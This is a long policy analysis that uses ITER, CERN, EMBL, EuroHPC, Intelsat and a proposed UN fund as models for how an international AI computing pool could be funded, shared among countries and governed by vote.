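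Scientists will get access to the ITER reactor through their governments. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) allows members to send visiting researchers and lend staff, and requires ITER to encourage laboratories in the members' fusion programmes to use the reactor. Researchers in a non-member country don't have this access unless the members unanimously agree to cooperate with that country or admit it.

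ITER's withdrawal rule would be useful in a computing treaty. No member can withdraw during the first ten years, and a member that leaves later still owes its share of the construction cost. Europe, as the host, cannot withdraw at all. Under CERN's Convention, by contrast, members could leave after seven years with little more than a year's notice. A country that had accepted limits on its own computing in exchange for a share of the pool would want its partners bound at least as tightly as ITER's members are.

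### ITER's delays and rising costs

According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), ITER was originally budgeted at about $5 billion and due to begin testing in 2020. The table shows how the plans have changed since 2010. Deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, will fuel the finished reactor.

| Plan | First operation | Operation with deuterium and tritium | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2020 | 2027 | About €13 billion |
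| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €18–22 billion up to first operation |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | A further €5 billion for the central organisation |

The figures for 2010 and the 2016 costs come from Kramer. The €13 billion is extrapolated from Europe's contribution, because the 2010 plan gave no total. In April 2016, outside reviewers confirmed that the central organisation needed another €4.6 billion and warned that the costs and dates were not yet reliable. They still expected operation with deuterium and tritium in 2032. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* gives 2035 as the date in the plan that ITER eventually used.

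The dates of first operation make ITER's latest delay look worse than it is. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) explains that the 2025 milestone would have been a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value. In 2034 a more complete machine should begin real research. Full magnetic energy has slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and the start of operation with deuterium and tritium has slipped by four. However, the start of deuterium-tritium operation is now twelve years later than in the 2010 plan.

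ITER's members have to cover its cost overruns. The GAO, which audits US government spending, found that the cost of the American part had grown by almost $3 billion since 2006 and its completion date had slipped by 20 years. European auditors reported in 2025 that the latest changes to the project would require another €4.2 billion from the EU and the other funders of its ITER agency, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. They warned that the EU's nuclear budget might not be able to sustain this.

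### What in-kind contributions did to ITER

ITER's members provide more than 80% of the resources for construction in kind, mostly as finished components. The founders divided the components into about 90 packages and allocated the packages among the seven members. Each member buys or makes its components through a national or regional body called a Domestic Agency. Governments probably liked this arrangement because it let them spend the money at home and gave their own companies experience in fusion technology.

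ITER's managers are therefore responsible for a machine whose suppliers mostly work for someone else. They cannot move a package from a slow member to a faster one unless the members concerned agree. In 2015 the incoming Director-General described, in comments published in ITER's annual report, a "complex in-kind procurement system" that needed a new kind of organisation. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported that an earlier management assessment had called ITER's leadership weak. The 2016 review found that trust between the central organisation and the Domestic Agencies was still not deep.

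ITER depends on every supplier of its vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped chamber in which fusion will take place, because the ring cannot close until every sector is on site and fits its neighbours. Slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026) describe the vessel as the first example of a major assembly problem. Four of its nine 440-tonne sectors come from South Korea and five from Europe. Engineers found faults where the sectors were to join, and cracks in the pipes of the thermal shields. The last European sector was not due until September 2026.

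In-kind contributions also hide the cost. ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* acknowledges that member governments do not have to publish the actual cost of most components, so nobody can add up a reliable total. For example, scaling up the US estimate of its own share gave about €44 billion in 2016, at least twice the figure in the same draft document. ITER considered the higher number highly inaccurate, partly because American contracts cost much more. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reported that the Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, declined to give an overall figure when journalists asked for one in 2024.

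This system is not the only cause of ITER's problems. ITER also cites the pandemic, quality problems, over-optimistic planning and the difficulty of building components never built before. A reactor paid for entirely in cash would have faced most of these. The project has also improved without changing how members contribute. According to ITER, it was slightly ahead of its new schedule and spent less than planned in 2024 and 2025. ITER (2026) reports that the members were still satisfied with its progress in June.

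The lesson for a computing facility is to collect money from members and have one team do the buying. A few companies supply most of the advanced AI chips, so members who contributed chips would often be buying ones the facility could have ordered itself. Land, buildings and electricity are safer to accept in kind, as Germany's gift to EMBL suggests, because the host has to provide them anyway.

### Chips can be bought separately

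An accelerator ring has to be complete before it can be used for physics, but a half-built computing cluster can do about half the work of a full one. Chatham House observes that a computing facility could grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects because its processors and servers are modular. A facility could open with its first thousand chips and add more as members paid. If a delivery were late, the facility would have less capacity than planned for a while, but the chips already in place would keep running.

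This also weakens the usual reason for pooling. Countries shared CERN's accelerators because none of them could afford one alone. A university that needs eight chips can buy them or rent them by the hour, so it gains little from a treaty. Pooling makes more sense for training runs that need thousands of chips at once, and for countries that cannot get chips because of export controls or a quota. Without a cap, many small users would do better with a grant to spend on cloud computing.

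CERN's members also have a reason to stay together that members of a compute facility would lack, because a government that leaves CERN cannot take a usable part of the accelerator with it. Chips work just as well in another building, so a member could ask for its share back, or a host could reassign some of them to its own users. The treaty would therefore have to make the facility the owner of the chips and specify what happens to them if a member leaves.

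### Chips wear out and fall behind

Scientific machines can remain useful for decades. When CERN's members amended its Convention in 1971 to provide for a more powerful accelerator, two accelerators from the original plan were still part of the programme. AI chips last about four years on average, according to the Centre for Future Generations. If a computing facility bought its chips when talks began and then took as long as CERN to set up, most of them would wear out before anyone could use them. A facility should therefore order its chips last, after the treaty, the building and the power supply.

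A pool that did not grow would also hold a shrinking share of the world's AI compute. If the world total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a facility that began with 1% of it would have less than 0.01% after four years, even if it replaced every broken chip. An aggregate cap would stop most of this decline, because with the world total fixed, the facility would keep its share as long as its members paid for replacements. A pool of chips would then be more like CERN's accelerators, which do not have to double in power every year to remain useful.

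Members would still need to pay for a new set of chips about every four years. A seven-year commitment, like EMBL's initial one, would cover almost two sets. CERN's Council can also set a minimum period of participation in a programme and a limit on spending, which gives managers a predictable income and protects members from an open-ended bill. ITER's arrangements fit less well because its members agreed to build one machine once.

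### Commercial secrets and private competitors

CERN can publish everything because its results have little direct commercial or military value. A computing facility could apply the same rule to some of its work, such as research on crop diseases or models for languages that companies neglect, but not to a health ministry's patient records or a model that might help someone design a weapon. For sensitive work like this, ITER's treaty is a better starting point because it lets the organisation delay publication while inventors obtain legal protection, and it restricts the project's equipment and technology to peaceful purposes.

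CERN also attracted physicists by offering them machines they could not find elsewhere in Europe. An AI facility would compete with companies that already own far more compute. The EU has budgeted €5.61 billion for its contribution to ITER in 2021–27. At 2025 prices, this would buy roughly 200,000 H100 chips, or about 1% of the world's AI compute, without buildings or power. A facility on that scale could be very useful to countries with almost no chips, but its size would not draw many researchers away from the leading laboratories.

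Chatham House nevertheless sees a case for a CERN-like institution focused on AI safety. It could give computing power to researchers from countries that have little. It could also produce things that companies have too little reason to pay for, such as public tests of model reliability, and offer scientists a career outside industry. With government funding and the legal status of an international organisation, it would be better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory. AI companies might then trust it to arrange access to their models for outside researchers who wanted to test and compare them.

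Most of Chatham House's objections concern this last role. The institution would depend on companies for information about their best systems, and they might gain too much influence over it. Copying models to an outside site could make them easier to steal. Safety researchers might learn less there than they would inside the companies. Chatham House also points out that many harms appear only when people use a system, and that no central laboratory can fully reproduce those conditions. It warns that the project might prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary".

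A facility that only provided computing time would avoid several of these problems, since a researcher training a small model on public data does not need any company's secrets. It would not avoid the rivalry between the United States and China, where most of the leading AI laboratories are based. Chatham House cites this rivalry in suggesting that an international governance body is arguably harder to start now than just after the Second World War. ITER shows that the two countries can share a large civilian project and keep paying for it through years of delay. But when they signed the ITER agreement in 2006, commercial fusion power was decades away, and neither stood to gain a quick advantage over the other. AI compute is already valuable to both, so they would have more reason to argue over who uses it.

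## What do existing shared computing schemes provide?

Several governments already pay for computing power for researchers at many institutions, and some share it across borders. These pools are small compared with the computing clusters of the largest AI companies, and most serve one country or region. But they show how managers divide time on a shared machine and how many people apply to use it.

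### Europe's shared supercomputers

The most substantial cross-border scheme is Europe's EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which runs shared supercomputers and has 35 member states. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) lists them as the 27 EU countries plus the United Kingdom, Turkey, Israel, Serbia, Norway, North Macedonia, Montenegro and Iceland. The European Commission and three industry associations are also members. EuroHPC's budget for 2021–27 is about €7 billion, of which the EU pays €3 billion, the participating countries a similar amount, and private members €900 million.

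In September 2024 EuroHPC had eight supercomputers running in eight countries, and two larger ones were on the way in Germany and France. Bas and Acelas report that the German machine, JUPITER, which opened in 2025, has 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each chip is about as fast as an H100, so JUPITER has roughly 0.14% of the world's AI compute.

Users apply for time on EuroHPC's machines through one of several routes, each with a ceiling. Regular projects may take up to 70% of the machines' time in a year, and very large projects up to 50% of the time on the biggest machines. A route for AI and other data-heavy work, meant mainly for companies and public bodies, may take up to 20% of the time on machines with AI chips. These ceilings add up to 140% on the biggest machines, so the routes cannot all reach them at once. A start-up that wants to train a model may therefore find that other users, such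 as climate scientists, have already taken the time.

The EU has also set up AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with data centres, support services and specialised staff. They are meant to help a wide range of users, including start-ups and small firms, develop and test AI models. EuroHPC's members plan to spend €2.1 billion of the existing budget on AI hardware, services and skills.

Early demand for computing time for AI was modest. Between 2021 and September 2023 EuroHPC received 120 applications related to AI, but 90 were for the small allocations that let users test or adapt their software. Eight of the other 30 projects were already running. EuroHPC may still have been considering some of the rest, so these figures don't give a success rate. EuroHPC did not open its route for AI projects until December 2023, and Bas and Acelas expected applications to rise sharply once the AI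 Factories opened.

They also recommend lowering the minimum amount of compute that AI projects must request from EuroHPC, which suggests that some researchers needed less than the minimum. They add that university groups often struggle to use very large amounts of compute productively. A country with few AI engineers would probably struggle more.

Bas and Acelas doubt that EuroHPC will help European companies train frontier models. A company could get only a fraction of a machine's time, and the leading European developers already had private suppliers. By 2024, xAI had reportedly built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, about four times the size of EuroHPC's JUPITER.

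Under a strict cap, though, Europe's pool would be much larger relative to the training runs allowed. Scher and colleagues would limit each run to 10²⁴ FLOP. If JUPITER's chips worked at half their rated speed, 20% of its time for a year would be enough for about 75 runs of that size, or two for each of EuroHPC's 35 states. At the higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a single run would take 13 years on the same 20% share.

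### National pools in the United States and India

In 2024, the US government opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to researchers and teachers based in the United States. Bas and Acelas put its speed at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would equal about 3,800 H100s if the estimate uses the number format common in AI training. They give an estimated budget of $2.6 billion for 2024–2030. Canada, the United Kingdom and the city of Beijing also have public schemes.

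India has promised more chips than NAIRR's pilot has. *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, an opinion piece Gill and Dhar wrote before the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, cites a commitment to make 38,000 GPUs available at subsidised rates. If all of these chips were as fast as an H100 GPU, they would make up about 0.2% of the world's AI compute. Users still have to pay the part of the price that the subsidy doesn't cover.

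Amandeep Singh Gill is the UN's envoy for digital technologies, and Vilas Dhar runs a foundation that funds AI projects. They warn that "compute sitting in Hyderabad does little for a researcher in Accra" unless countries agree on who may use it, how to schedule jobs, and how to share data and results. They give the example of two engineers working on the same forecast of West African harvests. The one in London can try a new version every half hour, while the one in Lagos may wait days. Although these times aren't measurements, weak access does make researchers learn more slowly from their mistakes.

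National pools could serve foreign users without building new facilities. If India reserved a tenth of its 38,000 GPUs for other countries, and those chips matched the H100, they could complete about 60 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, more than one for every country in Africa. The harder part would be persuading Indian taxpayers to subsidise foreign users while Indian start-ups were still waiting for chips.

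### Schemes for researchers in poorer countries

The University of Cape Town is building the African Compute Initiative, which it describes as Africa's largest GPU cluster for AI research. The cluster is part of a £58 million programme that Britain's foreign ministry runs with Canada's International Development Research Centre. iAfrica does not report the cluster's share of that money or its number of chips. The university hopes to have the cluster running within 12 months of the announcement, with about 100 active users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions within three years.

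These targets look achievable. The new cluster will use the same software as ilifu, a research cloud that serves more than 600 astronomers, biologists and others. But 300 users would average fewer than six per African country. The university will offer training workshops, particularly for early-career researchers and under-represented groups. A separate team will study who uses the cluster and what keeps others away, and will propose ways to divide the time fairly. Its findings could help anyone designing a larger pool, since there is little published evidence on how to share AI chips among institutions with very different levels of experience.

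Switzerland's International Computing and AI Network (ICAIN) is meant to have a wider reach. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, presents it as a "CERN for AI" without a single site. Partners around the world would pool computing power, data and skilled people for projects on climate, agriculture, health and humanitarian aid. In the report's example, AI Singapore would get access to a finished Swiss-made language model and use it to develop AI for South-East Asia. The report does not specify how much computing time ICAIN has or how a researcher would apply for it.

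The International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, which trains many scientists from developing countries, leads another computing consortium, ICOMP.

### The computing grid behind CERN's experiments

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which processes data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, shows that a large pool can work with its computers spread over many countries. According to Gill and Dhar, it links 170 computing centres in 42 countries, serves more than 12,000 scientists and runs millions of tasks a day. The centres keep their own computers and pledge capacity to the collider's experiments each year. Physicists submit their work through the experiment they belong to, and software sends it to a centre that can run it.

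Gill and Dhar want a similar network for AI. They attribute the grid's success to long investment in shared protocols, user authentication, and governance, as well as hardware. An AI network would need all of these too, but two differences would make it harder to run.

Physicists can analyse each particle collision separately, so they can divide a large job into thousands of pieces and send them to different countries. If one centre is slow, the others carry on. When developers train a large model, however, the chips must exchange results constantly, and a slow connection holds all of them up. Bas and Acelas note that, for this reason, companies usually keep each training run in one place, though they have split some between data centres. A grid of small sites would therefore suit inference and modest training runs better than a single very large run. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, this drawback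 would hardly matter, since one modest site could finish the largest permitted run.

Unlike the users of an AI pool, the grid's users also share a purpose. They belong to a few experiments whose leaders can agree on what to analyse first. The managers of an AI pool would have to choose between, say, a hospital in Peru and a language project in Ghana, and neither would benefit much from the other's results.

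| Scheme | Who pays | Capacity | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | EU, member states and industry | Eight supercomputers in 2024; JUPITER adds about 24,000 H100-equivalents | Researchers, companies and public bodies in member states |
| NAIRR pilot | US government and partners | About 3,800 H100-equivalents | Researchers and teachers in the United States |
| India's subsidised GPUs | Indian government and users | 38,000 announced | Mainly users in India |
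| African Compute Initiative | United Kingdom and Canada | No figure | A planned 300 users across Africa |
| ICAIN | Switzerland and partners | No figure | Partners in joint projects |
| LHC computing grid | Funders of the national centres | 170 centres in 42 countries | Scientists working on the collider's experiments |

### The proposed UN fund

A government outside these schemes might hope for help from the United Nations. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to pay for AI skills and infrastructure in countries that lack them. They wanted "innovative voluntary financing options" that took account of an advisory body's proposal for a global fund, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Guterres delivered his report in July 2025. The aim was to help every country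 reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

A minimum for every country is close to what an access guarantee would provide. But members had asked only for voluntary options, so no government would have to contribute, whereas CERN's members must pay their shares.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a $3 billion target for the fund. Anews reported that the fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, and for what he called inclusive ecosystems. He described the sum as less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company.

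The fund then made little visible progress. On 6 July Guterres told a UN meeting in Geneva that he would "shortly submit" his recommendations to the General Assembly (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He was still promising them in Shanghai on 17 July (Berker, 2026, *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI*). In mid-September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) described the fund as something Guterres had called for.

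*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 11 November 2026) describes building on the fund and Guterres's other initiatives as a key task for the next Secretary-General. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year. None of these accounts mentions a government that has pledged money, so the fund appears to end 2026 with a target but no budget.

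A related UN-supported network that will share knowledge and training in AI has gone further, with more than 20 states nominating centres for it. If the fund ever receives money, these centres could help to distribute it and teach people to use the chips.

### What $3 billion would buy

Suppose governments paid the full $3 billion and the fund spent it all on computing over four years, the average life of an AI chip. Scher and colleagues' 2025 price works out to about $31,000 per H100, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt of power per chip. The other costs in the table are rough assumptions.

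| Item | Cost per H100 over four years |
|---|---|
| Chip and server | $31,000 |
| Network and storage | $6,000 |
| Building, power supply and cooling, at $12 million per megawatt | $12,000 |
| Electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $3,500 |
| Staff and repairs | $5,000 |
| Total | $57,500 |

At that price the fund could buy and run about 52,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the world's AI compute. An equal split among 100 states would give each state 520.

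Newer chips would probably provide more computing for the same money. The speeds Bas and Acelas list imply that one GB200 does the work of about five H100s. The Centre for Future Generations expects to pay about €80,000 to buy and connect each GB200, or €16,000 per H100-equivalent. That is less than half the $37,000 in the table for an H100 with its network and storage. If the newer chips also used less electricity for the same work, the pool might hold close to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

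Even the smaller pool would be generous if the per-run limit were low. With 520 H100s running at half their peak speed, a state could complete about eight runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year. A pool of 10,000 H100s could give each of 150 states one free run a year and would cost about $575 million over four years on these assumptions. That is less than a fifth of the fund, so most of the money could go to training people and collecting data, as Guterres intends.

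With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, one run of the maximum size would occupy all 52,000 chips for almost 15 months, so the chips would wear out before a hundred states could each have a turn. States could still use their shares to train smaller models and run inference, but they would be far behind firms that could afford the largest permitted runs.

Private companies spend far more. Guterres said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in 2025. At that rate, companies spend the fund's $3 billion in a little over two days. The xAI cluster that Bas and Acelas describe had nearly twice as many H100s in 2024 as the fund could buy at the prices in the table.

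### Why none of this is a guarantee

Researchers usually win time on shared machines for a particular project. EuroHPC allocates its large shares to projects that apply, so a member country whose researchers write few strong proposals may get very little. The percentages in EuroHPC's access rules are ceilings and don't guarantee any country a minimum.

The promises are also temporary. EuroHPC's present budget ends in 2027, and the African Compute Initiative's published targets cover three years. Two foreign governments fund the programme behind the initiative, and either could spend its aid elsewhere.

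Funders can change the rules as well. In January 2024, the Commission proposed opening EuroHPC's machines, which had mainly served scientific research, to AI companies. The change became law in July, less than six months later. Bas and Acelas quote the amendment as requiring no extra money from the EU budget, only a redeployment of what EuroHPC already had. Scientists who had counted on the old arrangement now had to share the machines, though the change may well have been a sensible use of them.

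One recommendation by Bas and Acelas comes closer to a guarantee. They want the European Union's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, to have a reserve of computing time to use at its own discretion, including for testing those models. A treaty could give each member state a similar reserve. The state would then decide which of its researchers used the time, and would not have to compete for it every year against applicants with more experience.

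Somebody would still have to pay for the reserve every year. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the economist Elinor Ostrom's work to shared AI resources, including EuroHPC and NAIRR. Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed together for generations. She found that those that lasted tended to have clear rules about who could use the resource, cheap ways to settle disputes, and a link between what members took and what they contributed. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a shared resource is unstable if members can take from it without contributing.

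Any pool that runs on donations is vulnerable because its donors get little back and can stop giving. Under a global cap, countries that could not pay would contribute by limiting their own AI training and helping with inspections. That would give rich members a reason to keep paying, but the reason would be strong only if they believed that losing this cooperation would endanger them.

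## Who would hold the votes?

Governments that pay for a shared facility will expect to control it, and countries that limit their own AI training in exchange for computing time will also want a say. The members would make at least three kinds of decision, and could use different voting rules for them.

Whoever holds the votes would have to admit new members and set budgets, which mainly affects those who pay. They would also have to divide the computing time, which matters most to countries that have no other source of it. Someone would have to approve or refuse sensitive jobs, such as training a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses. A mistake in those decisions could harm people in countries that have never used the facility.

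### Equal votes at CERN and EMBL

Each member of CERN has one vote in the Council, however much it pays. Ordinary questions need a simple majority of the members voting, and a budget needs two thirds of them. Appointing a Director-General, approving a new programme or changing the scale of contributions requires two thirds of all members, whether or not they vote. In an organisation of 30 states where only 20 voted, 14 could pass a budget, but a new scale of contributions would need all 20.

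A CERN member loses its vote if it owes more than its combined contributions for the current and previous years. Two thirds of all members can restore the vote if the country fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A computing facility with poor members would need a similar exception. It should probably also keep voting rights separate from computing time, so that a country that lost its vote in a currency crisis could still give its universities access to the facility.

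EMBL, the molecular biology laboratory, also gives each state one vote. Its rules of procedure list 22 kinds of decision that need more than a simple majority (EMBL, 2025). Five of these, including changes to the programme, need unanimity. An abstention does not break unanimity, so a government can let through a proposal it dislikes without voting for it. Any two members can demand a secret ballot, which could help a poor country that wanted to vote against a donor.

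CERN admits a new state only if its members agree unanimously, but any country in the European Molecular Biology Conference, an older intergovernmental body, can join EMBL without a vote. A computing treaty could copy EMBL and let in every state that accepted the cap. If existing members could refuse a country that had complied with the cap, that country's access would depend on their goodwill.

### Votes in proportion to money or use

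ITER, the fusion project, weights members' votes by their contributions, but only for some decisions. Under the agreement in the Official Journal of the European Union, the seven members must agree unanimously on the total budget, the division of costs, new members and the choice of Director-General. They try to reach consensus on most other matters, including the annual budget, and hold a weighted vote if they fail. ITER's Council sets the weights and majorities in its own rules. If votes matched the shares of the construction cost (five elevenths for Europe, one eleventh for each of the others) and a simple majority were enough, Europe would need one partner to win.

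A unanimity rule protects India as much as it protects Europe when there are seven members, but with 150 members it would let any one of them block the budget.

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, began in 1964 with votes based on expected use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the founders estimated each country's use from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as other countries joined, but the rules kept it from going below 50.5%.

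Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a budget but could not block it for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The United States got these terms by promising to renegotiate them. From 1973 a new agreement capped the American share at 40% and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Small states might accept a similar deal in a computing facility, with few votes at first and a fixed date for new talks. That deal would be riskier, though. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, but a lead in AI might grow, which would give the leading country less reason to give up votes.

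Basing votes on use would also work badly for a computing facility. The countries with the most AI engineers would use the most computing time, so they would get the most votes and could then award themselves more time.

### Rules that need both payers and members

A double majority requires the support of most members and of members who together pay most of the money. EMBL uses a version of it for its annual budget, which needs the support of two thirds of the members voting. Those in favour must also pay at least two thirds of all contributions, unless only one voting member is against. Large contributors can therefore block a budget together, but not alone.

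The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, applies the idea to a much wider membership. If its Council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of both 60% of participating countries and countries that have made 60% of the contributions. This lets either group, donors or recipients, block a proposal.

The European Union set the voting rules for EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, in a 2021 regulation that it has since amended. The EU holds half of the votes and must cast them as a block, so nothing can pass without it. The participating states hold the other half, and how they divide it depends on the decision.

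| Decision | Who shares the states' half | Support needed besides the EU's |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting members, the administrative budget, conditions of access | All participating states, equally | Half of the states |
| Planning purchases and choosing sites | EU member states only | 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
| Contracts for one machine, or its sale to another owner | States that contributed to that machine, by contribution | States with half of those contributions |

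Norway belongs to EuroHPC but not to the EU, so it can vote on who may use EuroHPC's supercomputers but not on the plans for buying them. If it pays towards a particular supercomputer, it can also vote on that machine's contracts. The industry associations that belong to EuroHPC can attend meetings but not vote.

These arrangements are complicated, but they separate access from purchasing by giving a state that has paid for no machines the same vote on the conditions of access as one that has paid for several.

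### MacAskill's shares

William MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought, would give countries votes in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the limit on training. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the nine founders.

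The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the founders' separate consent and requires only two thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23% as non-voting shares, all other shares carried votes, and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make even the major decisions alone. MacAskill wants "meaningful constraints on US power", so a final treaty would have to restore the founders' consent or fix the American share of the votes as well as of the equity.

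His list of major decisions matters just as much for an access guarantee. It includes the release of a model, the choice of company to develop it, and whether a non-member is in good standing. It does not include the division of computing time or the price of using a model. The United States would therefore need partners' support to revoke a non-member's good standing, but it could apparently decide alone how much access a country in good standing would get.

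Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so a country in good standing with 50 million people and a share of about 0.06% would have no seat. It might not have a vote either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of full membership.

MacAskill concedes in a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his plan that the plan under-represents most of the world's people. He thinks it may still be the best feasible option, assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. He also writes that he has become more hesitant about the idea of an international AGI project since he first drafted the plan.

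### How much power a vote gives

A member with 13% of the votes may have more or less than 13% of the power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member's vote changes the result. The calculation starts with every combination of members whose yes votes would pass a proposal. A member is critical to a combination if the proposal would fail without its vote. Its index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

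If a facility's five members hold 52%, 15%, 13%, 10% and 10% of the votes, the largest member decides every vote alone under a simple weighted majority. It therefore has all the power although it holds barely half of the votes.

If a decision needs two thirds of the votes, A needs at least another 14.7%, which it can get from B alone or from any two of C, D and E. This gives 12 winning combinations. A is critical to all of them, because the others have only 48% between them. B is critical to the four in which at most one of C, D and E joins A and B. C, D and E are each critical to two. These counts add up to 22, so A has 12/22 of the power, B has 4/22, and C, D and E have 2/22 each.

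| Rule | Winning combinations out of 32 | A (52%) | B (15%) | C, D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of weighted votes | 16 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds of weighted votes | 12 | 12/22 (55%) | 4/22 (18%) | 2/22 (9%) |
| Two thirds of weighted votes and three of the five members | 11 | 11/23 (48%) | 3/23 (13%) | 3/23 (13%) |
| Two thirds of weighted votes and four of the five members | 5 | 5/17 (29%) | 3/17 (18%) | 3/17 (18%) |
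| One vote each, simple majority | 16 | 1/5 (20%) | 1/5 (20%) | 1/5 (20%) |

C pays more than D and E but has no more voting power than they do under any of these rules. Requiring three members to agree raises the power of the smallest members by almost half and hardly affects how easily the facility can act, since 11 combinations of members could still pass a decision, down from 12. Requiring four members, the closest match to MacAskill's two thirds of the founders, brings A's power much nearer to the others'. But only five combinations could then pass a decision, so the facility would often be unable to make one.

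The index treats every combination as equally likely, but real governments have allies. If B, C, D and E always voted together, they would have 48% of the votes. Under the two-thirds rule, neither they nor A could act without the other, and each would have half the power. The European countries negotiated as a bloc with the United States over Intelsat for much the same reason. The index also leaves out the power a large payer gets from being able to threaten to leave.

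### Should the payers or the users decide?

If 150 states had one vote each and ten of them paid 90% of the costs, the other 140 could double the budget and leave the ten to pay most of the increase. Few major funders would accept those terms. According to Forethought, the United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the first Intelsat negotiations partly because it expected them to want one vote per nation. Funders would be even more cautious about a treaty that bound them for many years, as ITER's does, because they couldn't leave if they were outvoted.

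A country without votes has only a promise of access. The paying members could move its jobs to the back of the queue or run them on the oldest chips, and still claim to have delivered every hour of compute they owed. The country could threaten to leave the cap, but that would be an extreme response to a few thousand poor-quality hours, and the others might not believe it. Votes are more useful in small disputes like this, which would come up every year. The right to attend meetings would help a little. CERN's *Council rules of procedure* allow two thirds of all members to grant observer status, and similar status at a compute facility would at least let a user country find out what the others were planning.

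Weighting votes by money also ignores the restraint and the help with inspections that countries contribute under a cap. A computing treaty could recognize these contributions as well as money by adapting EuroHPC's division of votes into two equal halves. The paying states would share half of the votes in proportion to their payments, and all states that kept to the cap would share the other half equally. A budget or a change in the rules would need a majority in each half. Payers could then refuse a budget they thought too high, and users could refuse new rules that made their computing time worth less. Large payers would have votes in both halves, but with 150 members their votes in the equally shared half would count for little.

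The main drawback is the risk of deadlock. If members could not agree on a new building, little harm would follow, but if they could not agree on a budget, the computing time would stop. The treaty could keep the previous year's budget in force until members adopted a new one. It could also copy Intelsat's 60-day rule and lower the required majority after a delay, but the users' half would have to keep its veto over cuts to guaranteed access so that the payers could not push those cuts through by waiting.

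### Taking computing time out of the voting

Members would have less reason to fight over votes if the treaty itself divided the computing time. EuroHPC already has a formula for this, but it is based on financial contributions. On each machine, the European Union gets time in proportion to its share of the cost, up to 50% on the largest machines and 35% on mid-range ones. The state or group of states that hosts the machine gets the rest. A country that has not helped to pay for a machine has no time of its own on it, and its researchers must compete for the EU's share.

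A formula for an access guarantee would have to start from countries' needs. One possibility is MacAskill's method for dividing reserved shares, which allocates half equally among countries and half by population. Suppose a pool of 10,000 H100s were divided this way among 150 states with six billion people in total. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 64 H100s running for a year at half their rated speed.

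| Population of the state | H100s if the split is equal | H100s if half is equal and half follows population | Time for one run of 10²⁴ FLOP under the mixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 67 | 34 | 22 months |
| 50 million | 67 | 75 | 10 months |
| 1.4 billion | 67 | 1,200 | 19 days |

With an equal split, every state could complete one such run a year. The mixed formula is fairer to people in large countries, but the smallest states would wait almost two years for each run. Negotiators might therefore give each state a minimum of 64 H100s and divide the rest by population. In a pool of 10,000 chips, the minimum would use up 9,600.

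A formula written into the treaty would also be hard to change. CERN and EMBL can amend their treaties only with every member's consent. Under the same rule, a large payer could not cut a small state's share without that state's agreement. But a state that gained from old population figures could also block an update, so the treaty should fix the method of calculation and let the figures update automatically.

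A fixed share is worth little if the pool shrinks, and members could still shrink it by voting for a smaller budget. EMBL's Council sets a multi-year spending limit that it can change only by unanimous vote. Users of a computing pool would need both a spending limit and a minimum amount of computing time that they could demand whatever the budget.

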